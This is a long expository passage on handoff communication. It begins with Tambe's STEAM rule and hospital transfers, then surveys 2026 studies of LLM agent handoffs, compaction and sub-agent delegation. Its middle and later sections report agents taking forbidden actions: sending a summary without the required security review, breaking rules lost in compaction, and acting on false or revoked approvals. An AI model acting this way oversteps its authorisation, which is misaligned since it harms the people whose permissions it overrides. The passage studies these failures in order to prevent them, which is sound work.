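A single low blood pressure reading may come from a badly fitted cuff. If the doctor asks for an intensive care bed and the reading was wrong, the larger hospital has cleared a bed for nothing. Tambe's extended rule adds δ (delta), the chance that the change really does threaten the plan, and C<sub>n</sub>, the nuisance cost of a false alarm. The sender should give the firm message when

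δ × τ × C<sub>mt</sub> > C<sub>c</sub> + (1 − δ) × C<sub>n</sub>

STEAM also has a weaker message that reports only a threat to the plan. This message has no nuisance cost but helps less if the danger is real.

Suppose clearing a bed unnecessarily wastes 60 minutes. A warning that the patient may need intensive care prompts the larger hospital to check for beds without reserving one, so it still loses 40 minutes if he needs one. The table gives the expected number of minutes lost with each choice, assuming nobody has called yet.

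| Chance that he needs intensive care | Say nothing | Warn that he may need it | Ask for a bed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, after one low reading | 32 minutes | 17 minutes | 47 minutes |
| 90%, after a second low reading | 97 minutes | 41 minutes | 11 minutes |

The doctor should give the warning after one reading and ask for the bed after two. The warning covers the case that joint intentions theory leaves out, in which the goal is in danger but still possible.

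### How the rule performed

Tambe compared three kinds of helicopter team. Cautious teams always communicated, reckless teams sent only messages with very high stakes, and balanced teams followed the cost rule. The cautious and balanced teams both completed the task in six versions of an attack mission that varied visibility, radio access and the cost of messages, but the cautious team sent 10 to 20 times as many messages. In the ordinary version, the reckless team got stuck on the way because it failed to send a message its members needed.

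In a transport mission, however, a reckless team managed with only one or two messages. When Tambe made the transport helicopters arrive late at the meeting point, that team failed, while the balanced team coped. A team that says little can do well while events follow the plan, so a test without surprises may make its silence look efficient.

STEAM used rough values (low, medium and high) and relied on people who knew the task to supply the costs. It estimated τ partly by assuming that teammates in the same place can see the same things. That assumption does not fit a handoff between distant hospitals, because the receiver usually cannot see the patient.

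### Updates on change and updates on a schedule

A simple model shows how often to send scheduled updates, and how the time lost with them compares with the time lost when updates are sent on change. Suppose each update takes c minutes, changes happen λ (lambda) times an hour on average, and each change wastes L minutes for every hour the receiver does not know about it.

If updates come every T hours, a change happens on average halfway between two of them, and the receiver is unaware of it for T/2 hours. The total cost per hour is

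c/T + λLT/2

This is lowest when T = √(2c/λL). Let c be 5 minutes and L be 20 minutes. For a stable patient whose condition changes once every 50 hours, λ is 0.02 and the best interval is five hours. For a worsening patient whose condition changes every two hours, λ is 0.5 and the best interval is one hour. A hospital that uses one schedule for both will call too often about the first patient or too rarely about the second.

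Reporting on change looks much less burdensome in this model. The burden is 0.1 minutes per hour for the stable patient, compared with 2 on the best schedule, and 2.5 for the worsening patient, compared with 10. But these figures assume that somebody notices every change at once and can always report it.

### What silence tells the receiver

In one of Tambe's early simulations, the receivers waited indefinitely because the sender could not report. A helicopter company was waiting for a message from a scout that had flown ahead to inspect the battle position, but the scout had crashed into a hillside. STEAM fixed this by specifying for the pilots that the task needed both the scout and the waiting group. If they learned that the scout had crashed, they could conclude that the task was impossible and go home.

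A receiver who cannot see the sender has to draw conclusions from silence. Klein and colleagues observe that a partner's inactivity carries meaning when both know what the partner would otherwise be doing. Bayes' rule, which gives the chance of a cause after an observation, shows how much meaning:

P(failed | silence) = P(silence | failed) × P(failed) / P(silence)

Suppose an automated monitor at a small hospital tracks a patient on a ventilator and sends reports to the hospital that will receive him. The monitor has a 5% chance of failing in any hour. A power cut can stop both the monitor and the ventilator, so the patient worsens in 80% of the hours in which the monitor fails, but in only 10% of the others. When the monitor is working, 98% of its messages get through.

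A working monitor that reports only when the patient worsens is silent in about 90% of hours. Silence is therefore almost as likely from a working monitor as from a broken one, and a silent hour raises the chance that the monitor has failed only from 5% to 5.5%. If the monitor instead sends a message every hour, whatever the patient's condition, a working one is silent only 2% of the time. A missed message then raises the chance of failure from 5% to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02), or 72%.

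| After an hour of silence | No agreement to report | Reports only on change | Message due every hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the monitor has failed | 5% | 5.5% | 72% |
| Chance that the patient has worsened | 13.5% | 4.6% | 61% |

If there is no agreement to report, the receiver learns nothing from silence, because no message will come whatever happens. If the monitor reports only on change, silence is mildly reassuring, because a working monitor would probably have reported a decline. But about 95% of the remaining danger lies in the hours when the monitor has failed and will send no report, and the receiver can take silence as a warning only if a report was due.

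Expected messages therefore protect against a failing sender, and the sender can also report changes as they happen to get urgent news through sooner. The receiver also has to act on a missed message, for example by telephoning the ward, since there is still a 28% chance that the monitor is working.

The regular message should depend on a fresh reading of the patient. A computer that sends "all well" every hour may keep doing so after its sensor has come loose, which would leave the receiver worse off than if it had sent nothing.

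### What a message has to contain

STEAM's basic calculation assumes that every message the sender sends informs the receiver. If a message informs the receiver only with probability u, the rule becomes τ × u × C<sub>mt</sub> > C<sub>c</sub>. For the patient with falling blood pressure, a one-minute voicemail that works half the time has an expected loss of 55 minutes, counting both the time spent on the message and the chance that it fails. A five-minute conversation that works 95% of the time has an expected loss of about 10 minutes.

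Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, separate three requirements for a useful message between large language model (LLM) agents. *Sufficiency* means the message's form can carry the information needed for the decision. *Selection* means the sender picks out the relevant facts. *Utilisation* means the receiver uses them correctly. They tested each requirement with small artificial tasks whose correct answers they could calculate, mainly using two sizes of the Qwen model, with a Gemma model as a check.

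Sending a probability is sometimes enough. In one task, three agents each had a separate sensor that correctly indicated whether a machine was faulty 70% of the time. If all three sensors indicate a fault and there is no other evidence, each agent should report 70%. The odds multiply to (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, so the machine is 93% likely to be faulty. Combining the Qwen agents' reports with the correct formula gave the exact answer in every case.

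In another task, one agent knew what a customer had ordered and another knew what the supplier had delivered. If there are two equally likely types of connector, each agent alone can say only that there is a 50% chance of a match. To find out whether the connectors match, the agents need to exchange the types rather than these probabilities. The full task also required checking capacity and temperature. Combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while a model that received the specifications got all 60 right.

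Chu and Shen measure the information that probabilities lose as

Δ<sub>P</sub> = H(Y | S, P*) − H(Y | S, U)

H is the remaining uncertainty about the answer Y, S is what everyone knows, P* is the agents' exact probabilities, and U is all their private evidence. In the simple connector case, the loss is the largest possible for a yes-or-no question. Across nine versions of another task, the larger Qwen model's actual penalty closely matched the calculated loss.

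A handoff can have the same structure as the connector task. The sending doctor knows that the patient now needs a particular drug, and the receiving doctor knows that the ward cannot give it at night. The sender has to name the drug, because if she reports only that the patient is "probably still fine for the ward", neither doctor can see the problem.

To test how agents choose what to send, Chu and Shen gave one agent a table of repair decisions and another the error code to look up. Their messages could total at most 64 tokens (short pieces of text). When the agent with the table had to send what it could without knowing the code, the receiver answered 74 of 100 questions correctly. When the other agent sent the code first, both Qwen models answered all 100 correctly. The advantage disappeared when a compact encoding let the whole table fit. Gemma often failed to send the error code, and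 asking first did not help it.

The larger Qwen model answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly even though it received all the information it needed, in a table of 1,024 entries in compact code. It got all 25 right when Chu and Shen let it reason for longer. Similarly, a sender who forwards an entire patient record may include the crucial reading without making it easy to find in time.

The tasks were well-defined and used small models. Their facts did not change, so no agent had to notice that something it had already sent was no longer true.

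## Experiments on what AI agents pass on at a handoff

An AI agent may hand over a task because its context window (the text a model can take into account at once) is full, because the next step belongs to an agent with another role, or because the work has become too hard for it. The receiver often knows about the earlier work only from the sender's note.

Several research groups tested the messages that AI agents send at a handoff in 2026. These experiments concern the duty to brief and do not test whether a sender reports later changes. They are still relevant to updates, because a sender that softens a firm requirement in its first message could do the same in a later one.

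### How a blocker becomes a suggestion

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, tracked what happens to a blocker when one agent writes a note about it for another. In one of their tasks, a company wants to send a summary to an outside vendor before a deadline. Company policy requires a security review first, and nobody has approved the summary. Separate calls to language models then play three parts:

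1. A reviewer with access to the full policy finds that the approval is missing.
2. A writer turns this finding into a handoff note, such as a summary or a plan.
3. An executor reads the note and picks an action from a fixed list. It can see the goal and some background, but not the full policy or the approval record.

In this example, the note still mentioned the approval, but as a formality that should not cause a missed deadline. The executor acknowledged that the approval was missing and asked to send the summary anyway. The company's permission had not changed between the first step and the last.

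Sun and colleagues describe a blocker with four fields:

- *Stop status:* nobody may send the summary yet.
- *Prerequisite:* the security review has to approve it.
- *Owner:* the person or team that can give the approval.
- *Fallback:* a permitted alternative, which here is to request approval.

A blocker counts as deactivated if the note no longer makes the action wait for it, or leaves out details that the executor needs. The main experiment had 1,296 episodes with six model configurations. The reviewer found the blocker in every episode, so any loss happened afterwards. The table gives the main results.

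| How the writer treated the blocker | Episodes | Blockers deactivated | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed it on in full | 336 | 0% | 0% |
| Left the approval for the next agent to deal with | 120 | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Cited an earlier case or exception | 120 | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Fitted it into a plan already under way | 72 | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeated that the risk was low | 72 | 76.4% | 33.3% |
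| Compressed it over several steps | 72 | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Compressed it but kept the fixed fields | 72 | 27.8% | 0% |

Leaving the approval to the next agent, which Sun and colleagues call ownership deferral, did the most harm. The note gave the executor a vague duty to check, without naming anyone who could grant the approval. The executor could then treat the check as optional.

Compression over several steps damaged almost every note but led to about half as many forbidden actions. Nearly half of the compressed notes still contained the fallback, which may have led some executors to choose a permitted action. One model simulated the steps by writing the whole sequence in a single reply.

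Across all conditions, GPT-5.4-mini took no forbidden actions, although 22.7% of its episodes had a deactivated blocker, while DeepSeek V4-Pro in thinking mode took a forbidden action in 58.3% of episodes. A company that tests a handoff format with one model therefore can't assume the format will be safe with another.

### Repairing the note or checking the action

Sun and colleagues next took 64 notes, nearly all of them damaged, and tested each with two executor set-ups. With the original notes, executors recognised the blocker in 6.2% of runs and chose a forbidden action in 85.2%. After the researchers inserted all four fields, recognition rose to 99.2% and forbidden actions fell to zero.

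In a related test, the researchers identified which field accounted for most of the effect by having models write new notes for the same kinds of task, then adding one field at a time.

| Added to the note | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.2% |
| Prerequisite only | 73.4% |
| Owner only | 21.9% |
| Fallback only | 10.9% |
| Stop status only | 0% |
| All four fields | 0% |

Telling the executor to stop was enough, and telling it that the security review had not approved the summary made little difference. The executor still needs the other fields to determine whom to ask and what would allow it to continue.

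The researchers also left the 64 damaged notes unchanged and changed the executor's instructions instead. Telling it to check for authorisation cut forbidden actions from 85.2% to 1.6%. A stricter prompt, a simulated permission lookup, and an instruction to ask a person for approval each cut them to zero. But 95.3% of the notes still had a deactivated blocker, so the handoff would have looked successful to anyone who checked only the executors' actions.

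The damage to the note matters if another agent later reads it without those instructions. A check at the point of action, like a lock on Piper Alpha's pump, can prevent harm, but it doesn't show the next shift what is wrong. A careful designer would use the check and also repair the note.

The researchers designed the writing conditions to push writers to soften the blocker, for example with a deadline or repeated assurances that the risk was low, so these percentages do not estimate how often agents lose blockers in ordinary work. They also told executors to treat the note as authoritative, to stop for an explicit blocker, and to carry on if the note contained only a caveat. An executor that followed these instructions would act on a note that had reduced the blocker to a caveat. The experiment is therefore good evidence that trusting such a note is dangerous, but weaker evidence that agents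 would trust one without being told to.

The scoring also relied partly on the writer's own judgement of its note. As a check, five other models judged 240 notes without knowing how the experimenters had produced them. By majority vote, they found deactivated blockers in 1.6% of the notes meant to preserve blockers and 90.4% of the others, which supports the main contrast. However, the judges agreed with the original scoring only 65% of the time on whether a note named the owner, so the figures for that field are less reliable.

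### Recent messages, structured notes or the full history

A receiver needs to know about more than blockers. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) introduces HSC-Bench, a set of 1,039 tasks that another agent has already begun. In 300 of them, the receiver has to find the lines of code relevant to a reported software problem. The other 739 are synthetic and test whether the receiver keeps to earlier choices, takes account of completed actions, and reports unfinished coding work correctly.

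The researchers gave six models the same earlier work in different forms. A *recent transcript* contained the last part of the history word for word. For the *structured state*, GPT-4.1 turned the history into an organised record of facts, commitments, completed actions and remaining work. The two were equally long. In the synthetic tasks, the researchers also tested each model with the *full history*.

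All six models found code better with structured state. Their scores rose by 0.114 to 0.162 on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards finding the right lines and penalises returning wrong ones, though the best score was only 0.263. Much of the gain came from facts that were no longer in the recent messages. Structured state kept an average of 93.0% of the locations of relevant files the first agent had come across, compared with 12.6% for the recent transcript.

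For the synthetic tasks, the table gives the average share of requirements each model met and the share of tasks in which it met all of them.

| Receiving model | Average score: recent / structured / full | All requirements met: recent / structured / full |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 89.7 / 92.8 / 94.5 | 44.7% / 52.1% / 57.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.2 / 91.1 / 92.8 | 41.1% / 50.2% / 52.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 85.3 / 89.5 / 92.7 | 35.0% / 47.2% / 55.3% |
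| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 86.7 / 89.8 / 92.4 | 36.7% / 47.2% / 51.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 78.0 / 85.8 / 90.7 | 30.7% / 42.9% / 53.9% |
| Kimi K2 | 82.8 / 79.5 / 88.9 | 27.5% / 36.5% / 42.2% |

Kimi K2 is the exception, because its average score fell with structured state even though it completed 67 more tasks without a mistake. It got better at keeping track of conversations, but its average on tasks with tools fell by 9.4 points. If a single missed requirement would spoil the work, the number of tasks completed without a mistake matters more than the average score.

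But that number depends heavily on the scoring rules. When Li and colleagues also required the model to report an order's status correctly in a specific field, only GPT-5.4 still did better with structured state than with the recent transcript. The other five models' completion rates were 4 to 10 percentage points lower with structured state, though for four of them the difference could have been due to chance. GPT-5.4 had also written and screened the synthetic tasks, which may have given it an advantage.

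Every model did best with the full history, but a long task may produce more history than a model can read. Even with the full history, GPT-5.4 met every requirement in only 57.9% of tasks, compared with 85.3% when the researchers gave it the correct final state directly. It did worse with a summary in ordinary prose than with the recent transcript, averaging 87.3.

In rare cases, receivers repeated work that the note recorded as finished. In one task, the first agent had already updated a customer's address and only a report remained. Qwen, working from structured state, updated the address again and never submitted the report. Li and colleagues examined 19 tasks in which both kinds of note clearly recorded the completed update, and found two repeats in 114 runs with structured state and none with the recent transcript. Repeating an address update is usually harmless, unlike repeating a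 payment.

### The cost of taking over unfinished code

An incomplete handoff can also waste the receiver's time without causing a mistake. *Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) measured the extra work a coding agent does to rediscover what its predecessor knew. A Qwen model began work on 75 real software problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that tests whether an agent's code changes solve the problem. The researchers interrupted it after its first code change, after its first test result, and after its first change following a failed test, if it got that far. This produced 181 handoffs.

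At each handoff, three models took over from the same files. They received the files either alone or with a full log of the first agent's work, a prose summary, or structured notes with fixed headings. There were 2,172 runs in total. The table shows the median number of recorded actions and tool results per run, then the share of problems solved.

| Receiving model | Files only | Full log | Summary | Structured notes |
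|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 99; 46.4% | 41; 52.5% | 53; 51.4% | 55; 50.8% |
| Gemma | 49; 42.5% | 21; 49.2% | 33; 44.2% | 39; 43.6% |
| Devstral | 175; 34.3% | 73; 49.2% | 123; 43.6% | 125; 44.8% |

Any account of the earlier work cut the number of steps by 20% to 59% and the amount of text the models had to process by 42% to 63%. These figures exclude the work of writing the notes. The effect on success was smaller. The full log helped all three models solve more problems, but the notes clearly helped only Devstral.

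The full log or a summary helped most when the first agent had just responded to a failed test. At those handoffs, Devstral solved 38.7% of problems with either one and 19.4% from the files alone. Changed files don't show which test failed or why the agent made the change. An incoming plant operator who finds a closed valve is in a similar position if the log doesn't explain why someone closed it.

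The receiver's first prompt was almost nine times as long with the full log as with the notes, and some receivers spent effort separating old dead ends from useful evidence in the log. The notes sometimes left out an exact test command or an important warning. In one case, the structured notes did not make clear whether the code had passed its tests. The agent using them failed, while agents with the log or the summary succeeded.

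Unlike Sun and colleagues, KC and Budathoki told receivers to treat the notes as historical evidence and to check important claims against the current files. Some receivers still followed a predecessor's mistaken interpretation. Telling receivers to verify notes therefore reduces the risk from a bad note but does not remove it.

### Finishing only what remains

Checking is hardest when the first agent has done something nobody can easily undo. *Do Not Restart* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay an invoice and email the receipt. The agent chooses an invoice, the user confirms it, and the payment goes through. A second model then takes over. If it starts again, it may pay twice. If it sees the payment and assumes the task is finished, the user never gets the receipt.

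Deng and colleagues designed a system to make the second model do only the remaining work:

1. Before the second model proposes anything, the system builds a "contract" from the user's request, the history and the records of completed actions. The contract lists what is done, what remains and which actions are allowed. Neither model can then change it.
2. The second model writes a complete plan for the remaining work. Where possible, it tries the plan out on a copy of the live system.
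3. A checker compares the whole plan with the contract. It rejects a plan that would pay again or that leaves out the receipt, before the plan has changed anything.
4. The system carries out the plan, and counts a step as complete only when the live system confirms it.

The order matters because the second model could forget a task. If it listed its own remaining tasks and overlooked the receipt, its plan would match the list, and comparing the two would not reveal the omission.

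In five sets of tests, GPT-5.4-mini began the tasks and GPT-5.5 took over the harder remaining work. This pair succeeded in 70.8% of tasks on average, compared with 69.6% for GPT-5.5 alone, and cost about a third as much. When Claude Haiku 4.5 began and GPT-5.6 Sol finished, the success rate was five percentage points lower than when Sol worked alone.

The researchers also added the parts of the system one at a time for the first pair. When GPT-5.5 simply took over, the success rate was 58.9%. Adding the contract raised it to 62.1%, the complete plan to 65.4%, and the checks to 70.8%. The list of remaining work helped on its own, but more than half of the improvement came from making the receiver plan the whole job and from the checks.

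In an audit, the contract included 62 of the 68 lasting changes that the tasks required. The six it missed were updates that the user had implied without naming what to update. Later checks stopped four of those attempts, but in the other two the system reported success with the work unfinished.

The system also has a rule for a contract that goes out of date during the work. If an action changes the live system and something then fails, the attempt ends, and any new attempt must start with a new contract based on the current situation. This prevents the second model from continuing with outdated information, but only if the failure is visible in the live system.

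### What carries over to real deployments

Most of these experiments used invented tasks with clear permissions and short lists of actions. Studies of compaction are closer to everyday use. In compaction, an agent whose context window is filling up writes a summary, discards most of the history and continues from the summary. The same model is usually both sender and receiver, but after the handoff it knows little more about the earlier work than a different model would.

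*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined compaction in leading models on long tasks. Two of the tasks required an agent to rebuild an existing program under three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, the first summary left out about one rule and the tenth about two. The agents could reread their code from disk, but the rules had appeared only in the discarded conversation.

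The researchers also looked at real sessions between users and coding agents. Summaries dropped instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. For example, a user who asks for a new feature and forbids changes to the database may get the feature from an agent that no longer knows about the restriction. The finding is some of the best evidence that the problem Sun and colleagues created in their experiments also occurs in practice.

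An agent can stop following a rule that is lost from its context. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested seven models in 1,323 episodes. The models never broke the rules while the rules were visible, but they did in 30% of episodes after compaction replaced the earlier context with a summary. They still committed no violations when the summary kept the rule, but broke it in 38% of episodes when the summary left it out.

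Summaries can also contain rules or permissions that nobody gave. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, compared the summaries of two small models with a record of what they were allowed to do. Between 1.2% and 2.4% of summaries contained an unfounded restriction, and between 0.1% and 1.3% contained a false approval. These rates are much lower than those of Sun and colleagues, perhaps partly because nobody was pressing Chu's models to weaken a blocker. The two studies also measured different errors. Chu's figures may be too low because the AI judges read only summaries that a simple program had flagged.

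The false approvals were rare, but agents that inherited one took an unauthorised action in 24 of 120 runs across two sets of tests. When Chu replaced the false sentences with neutral text, the number fell to 7. Chu decided to combine the two sets only after seeing the results, and a later set showed a smaller fall, from 17 to 11 of 48 runs. The invented restrictions had a less certain effect. In the test Chu planned in advance, removing them did not clearly change how often agents asked for permission.

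AI models did much of the judging in these studies, and they may share blind spots with the models they judged. Chu labelled 60 of the summaries without AI help and agreed with the AI judges on 78%. Chu found unsupported statements more often than the AI judges did, as did a second person who labelled 30 of the 60. All of these papers are recent preprints, so other researchers may still find errors in them. A receiver may not obey a requirement even when the note mentions it. This finding is the most likely to hold up, because several teams found something similar with different models and tasks. The exact percentages probably won't apply to another company's agents.

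Some of the false approvals in Chu's experiments were real approvals that had been withdrawn. In one task, Ben Mehta approved renaming a folder, then withdrew his approval two steps later. The agent then wrote a summary that still listed the approval as valid, and its successor renamed the folder in two of four runs. Because Mehta withdrew his approval before the handoff, an accurate summary would have solved the problem. If he had withdrawn it after the handoff, even an accurate summary would have become out of date, and the successor would have needed an update.

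## Experiments on changes after an AI agent has delegated work

Suppose Ben Mehta approves renaming the folder, and an agent gives the job to a sub-agent, a second agent it launches to do part of its work. The sub-agent begins with a copy of the first agent's conversation, including the approval. Mehta then withdraws his approval but tells only the first agent, so the sub-agent still renames the folder.

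The first agent, or parent, is the sender, and the sub-agent is the receiver. Unlike a hospital whose patient has left, the parent may still be running and may already have the correction, but nothing passes it to the sub-agent.

### A copy that stops changing

Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, examined this problem in three open-source frameworks, the software that starts agents and passes information between them. In one of them, OpenClaw, it arises as follows:

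1. At time t₀, the parent starts a sub-agent, which receives a copy of the parent's memory, including the chat history.
2. The parent carries on without waiting, and the two agents run separately.
3. The parent's memory changes, for example because the user withdraws an instruction.
4. The sub-agent keeps working from the copy made at t₀.

If m(a)|<sub>t</sub> is the parent's memory at time t, and m(b) is what the sub-agent inherited, then after the change

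m(b) = m(a)|<sub>t₀</sub> ≠ m(a)|<sub>t</sub>

A sub-agent may miss a correction even if the parent agent saves it. An OpenClaw agent can keep information in its chat history or write it to a database or text file, depending on the language model's output. If the parent leaves Mehta's new instruction in its chat history, a sub-agent that checks the file will not find it.

The other two frameworks, Agent Zero and Hermes, start a sub-agent with instructions for its role instead of a full copy of the parent's memory. The sub-agent then has less information that can go out of date, but a correction still does not reach it while it is working. Cai and colleagues blame the design of the frameworks, so replacing the language model would not fix the problem.

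Researchers have paid less attention to changes after delegation than to how agents store information. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works and found more on accumulating and retrieving information than on governing it. They report that researchers have studied revising stored information, but not propagating the revisions.

### A shared log of revisions

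Cai and colleagues propose a log that the parent and all its sub-agents can read. The framework can add entries but never alter old ones. The log would work like this:

1. The framework divides the parent's memory into segments, so that each entry can identify what changed.
2. When the parent changes or withdraws a segment, the log records which segment it was, the time, and whether the entry is an update or a revocation.
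3. Before acting on something it inherited, the sub-agent searches the log for a later revocation of that segment.
4. If it finds one, it must treat the inherited information as invalid.

For an item c that sub-agent b inherited at t₀, the rule is

valid(c, b, t₀) ⇔ the log has no entry ⟨revoke, seg(c), t⟩ with t > t₀

When Mehta withdraws his approval, the parent records a revocation. The sub-agent finds the revocation just before it would have renamed the folder and stops, without needing a copy of everything else the parent has learned.

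The formula covers revocations but not updates. If Mehta still wanted the folder renamed but chose a different name, the log would contain an update but no revocation, so the old name would pass the check. In a worked example, Cai and colleagues treat earlier information as stale once it has been updated. That rule is better for a handoff, because acting on a superseded instruction can do as much damage as acting on a cancelled one.

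A sub-agent could also read the revocation and continue anyway, since its response depends on the language model. In a stronger version of the proposal, the framework checks the log when the sub-agent tries to commit its work. If the work relies on an outdated revision, the framework rejects it, delays it, or makes the agent check again. To do this, the framework must identify which information the work relied on, which is easy if the agent edited version 6 of a file but much harder if it drew a conclusion from a long conversation.

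With such a log, the parent would not have to find and message every sub-agent. It would still have to record each correction promptly, and every sub-agent would have to check the log before acting. A sub-agent could spend an hour on a cancelled job before reaching an action that prompted a check, so the parent would still need to send urgent cancellations directly. Cai and colleagues did not measure how well the log works.

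### Passing on an old conclusion

In *The Delegation Danger Band*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) tested what happens when a sub-agent inherits a conclusion that its parent has since replaced. In one example, the parent first sees grocery purchases of $40 and $30 and a dining bill of $50, and concludes that groceries are the largest expense. Two more dining bills, for $25 and $40, then make dining the largest.

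The sub-agent has to name the largest category. It receives the information under one of three policies:

| Policy | What the sub-agent receives | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Reset | The evidence only | All five bills |
| Selective | The evidence and the current conclusion | The bills and "Dining leads" |
| Full | The evidence, the current conclusion, and 1 to 32 copies of the old conclusion | The bills, "Dining leads", and "Groceries is highest" up to 32 times |

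The evidence is always enough to work out the right answer, so if a sub-agent does worse under the full policy than under reset, a lack of information cannot be the reason.

The main tests used models from the Qwen3 family on invented addition and counting problems with a fixed list of possible answers. The models were all small by current standards, with between 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The table gives approximate accuracy, calculated from the reported baselines and differences.

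| Model size, in parameters | Reset | Selective | Full, with 32 old copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 53% | 82% | 53% |
| 1.7 billion | 66% | 97% | 47% |
| 4 billion | 82% | 100% | 97% |
| 8 billion | 85% | 100% | 98% |
| 14 billion | 80% | 100% | 100% |

The 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 19 percentage points lower than when it had the evidence alone. The smallest model followed the old conclusion almost as often, but it had also gained a lot from the current conclusion. The gain and the loss cancelled out, so the smallest model looks less affected than it was.

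With one copy of the old conclusion, the 1.7-billion-parameter model was still 24 points more accurate than with the evidence alone, because the current conclusion helped it. This advantage shrank as the number of copies grew, and the model was clearly worse off only at 32 copies. The harm came entirely from the addition problems, where accuracy fell by 38 points, while accuracy on the counting problems did not change.

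Hu and Ramachandran tested whether the extra text alone had confused this model. In 40 of the scenarios, they replaced the old conclusions with neutral text of the same length, and the model scored 33 points higher than with the evidence alone. Repeating the correct conclusion helped by a similar amount, so neither length nor repetition explains the harm from the old conclusions. Letting the model reason before answering did not remove the effect.

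In the same subset, the model lost 15 points when the old conclusions came last in the notes and gained 14 when they came first. In an ordinary conversation the old conclusions come first, because the correction follows the mistake. The harmful order is more realistic for a system that keeps copying an old working summary to the end of the context, the situation Hu and Ramachandran say they are modelling.

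### Old conclusions that the parent wrote itself

The experimenters had written the notes in these tests from templates. To make the handoff more realistic, they had a parent model write its own note from the early evidence, then gave it the missing bills and had it write a corrected note. A sub-agent running the same model then received both notes, with the old one again repeated up to 32 times.

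The 1.7-billion-parameter model now lost 17 points with a single copy of the old note and 43 points with 32 copies. However, its parent had reached the old conclusion and then corrected it properly in only half of the 60 scenarios. In those 30, the model lost 26 points with 32 copies. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters were not clearly harmed.

These notes listed the running totals behind the old conclusion. When the parent instead passed on a brief note without the totals, no model's performance suffered. An outdated note may therefore be more dangerous when it includes the supporting figures, because they make it look carefully checked.

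Larger models' performance can also drop. Llama-3.1-8B, from a different family, performed steadily on the counting problems at every difficulty but lost 14 points on a harder set of addition problems.

### When the correction is missing

In all the tests described so far, the sub-agent could compare the current conclusion with the old one. Hu and Ramachandran also removed the current conclusion, leaving the evidence and 32 copies of the old one. All four models they tested this way usually followed the old conclusion.

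| Model size, in parameters | Accuracy with evidence only | Accuracy with evidence and old conclusion | Answers that followed the old conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 55% | 22% | 69% |
| 1.7 billion | 64% | 1% | 97% |
| 4 billion | 85% | 10% | 90% |
| 8 billion | 84% | 6% | 94% |

This test is the most like a missed update. The 8-billion-parameter model got 6% right when it had only the old conclusion and 98% when it also had the current one, even though the old one outnumbered the current one 32 to 1. The model could do the sums, but it apparently relied on the old note unless another note contradicted it. A single correction greatly improved accuracy, at least for the larger models.

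The test differs from a real missed update in two ways. These sub-agents had all the bills and could have found the mistake by adding them up, whereas a sub-agent that never hears of a change may have no evidence of it. But few sub-agents would inherit the same wrong conclusion 32 times, and the paper gives no results for fewer copies of it without a correction.

Also, when the sub-agent received a correction, it had it before starting work, so the experiment cannot show whether a sub-agent would change course halfway through a task or undo what it had already done.

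### Choosing what the sub-agent inherits

Curated handoffs, the selective policy, did better than full inheritance with 32 old copies on all three sets of problems. Averaged over the four models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, accuracy rose by 0.21 on the invented problems, 0.10 on MuSiQue and 0.07 on HotpotQA. MuSiQue and HotpotQA are sets of questions that require combining facts from several passages. On the invented problems, the 1.7-billion-parameter model gained 0.50, while the two largest models gained only 0.02 to 0.03.

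These gains are an upper bound because the experimenters knew which conclusion was out of date, removed it, and supplied the correct one. A real parent agent has to identify the outdated information itself, and might discard something the sub-agent needs. Curation also happens before the sub-agent starts, so it cannot remove information that becomes outdated later.

It was less reliable to start some models afresh and give others everything, based on each model's accuracy with the evidence alone. Compared with full inheritance, this rule gained 0.05 on the invented problems, lost 0.05 on MuSiQue and made almost no difference on HotpotQA. A company that tuned such a rule on one kind of work could make its agents worse at another.

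### Marking old copies as invalid

Computer processors have long had a similar problem. Each core keeps copies of the data it uses in a small, fast memory called a cache. When one core changes an item, the other cores' copies become out of date. Many designs mark those copies as invalid instead of sending the new value to every core. A core fetches the new value only when it next needs it.

Parakhin (2026), in *Token Coherence*, applies this method, called cache invalidation, to documents that AI agents share. Suppose agents A and B both have version 6 of a plan:

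1. A asks a central service for permission to edit the plan. Only one agent can have this permission at a time.
2. A saves its changes as version 7.
3. The service sends B a short notice that its copy is invalid.
4. When B next needs the plan, it must fetch version 7 before going on.

The notice signals that something has changed but leaves out the details. In Parakhin's simulations, a notice takes 12 tokens and a typical document takes 4,096. B can ignore ten successive revisions of a plan it is not using and then fetch only the latest.

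The notice might arrive late, so the design also includes "bounded staleness", a limit, K, on how long an agent may use an old copy. If K is zero, the agent checks with the central service every time it uses the document. A larger K means fewer messages but lets the agent work from old information for longer. The limit could protect B even if a notice were lost, much as a pilot's departure clearance expires at a set time without another call from the controller.

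However, Parakhin does not define the limit, K, consistently. It is a number of reasoning steps in one place and a number of document changes in another. The formal rule subtracts the version number an agent last fetched from the number of steps it has taken, which measures neither. An agent that has taken ten steps and last fetched version 9 would score 1 whether it fetched that version one step ago or eight.

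Parakhin used a program to check the roughly 2,400 states that three agents sharing one document could reach, and reports that none broke the limit when K was 3. But the published rules let an agent read its copy any number of times without fetching a new one, and five reads in a row would break the limit. The check probably included a restriction that the published rules leave out, so it is weak evidence for the bound. It did show that invalidation is necessary, because without it two agents could each have their own edited version of the document, both apparently current.

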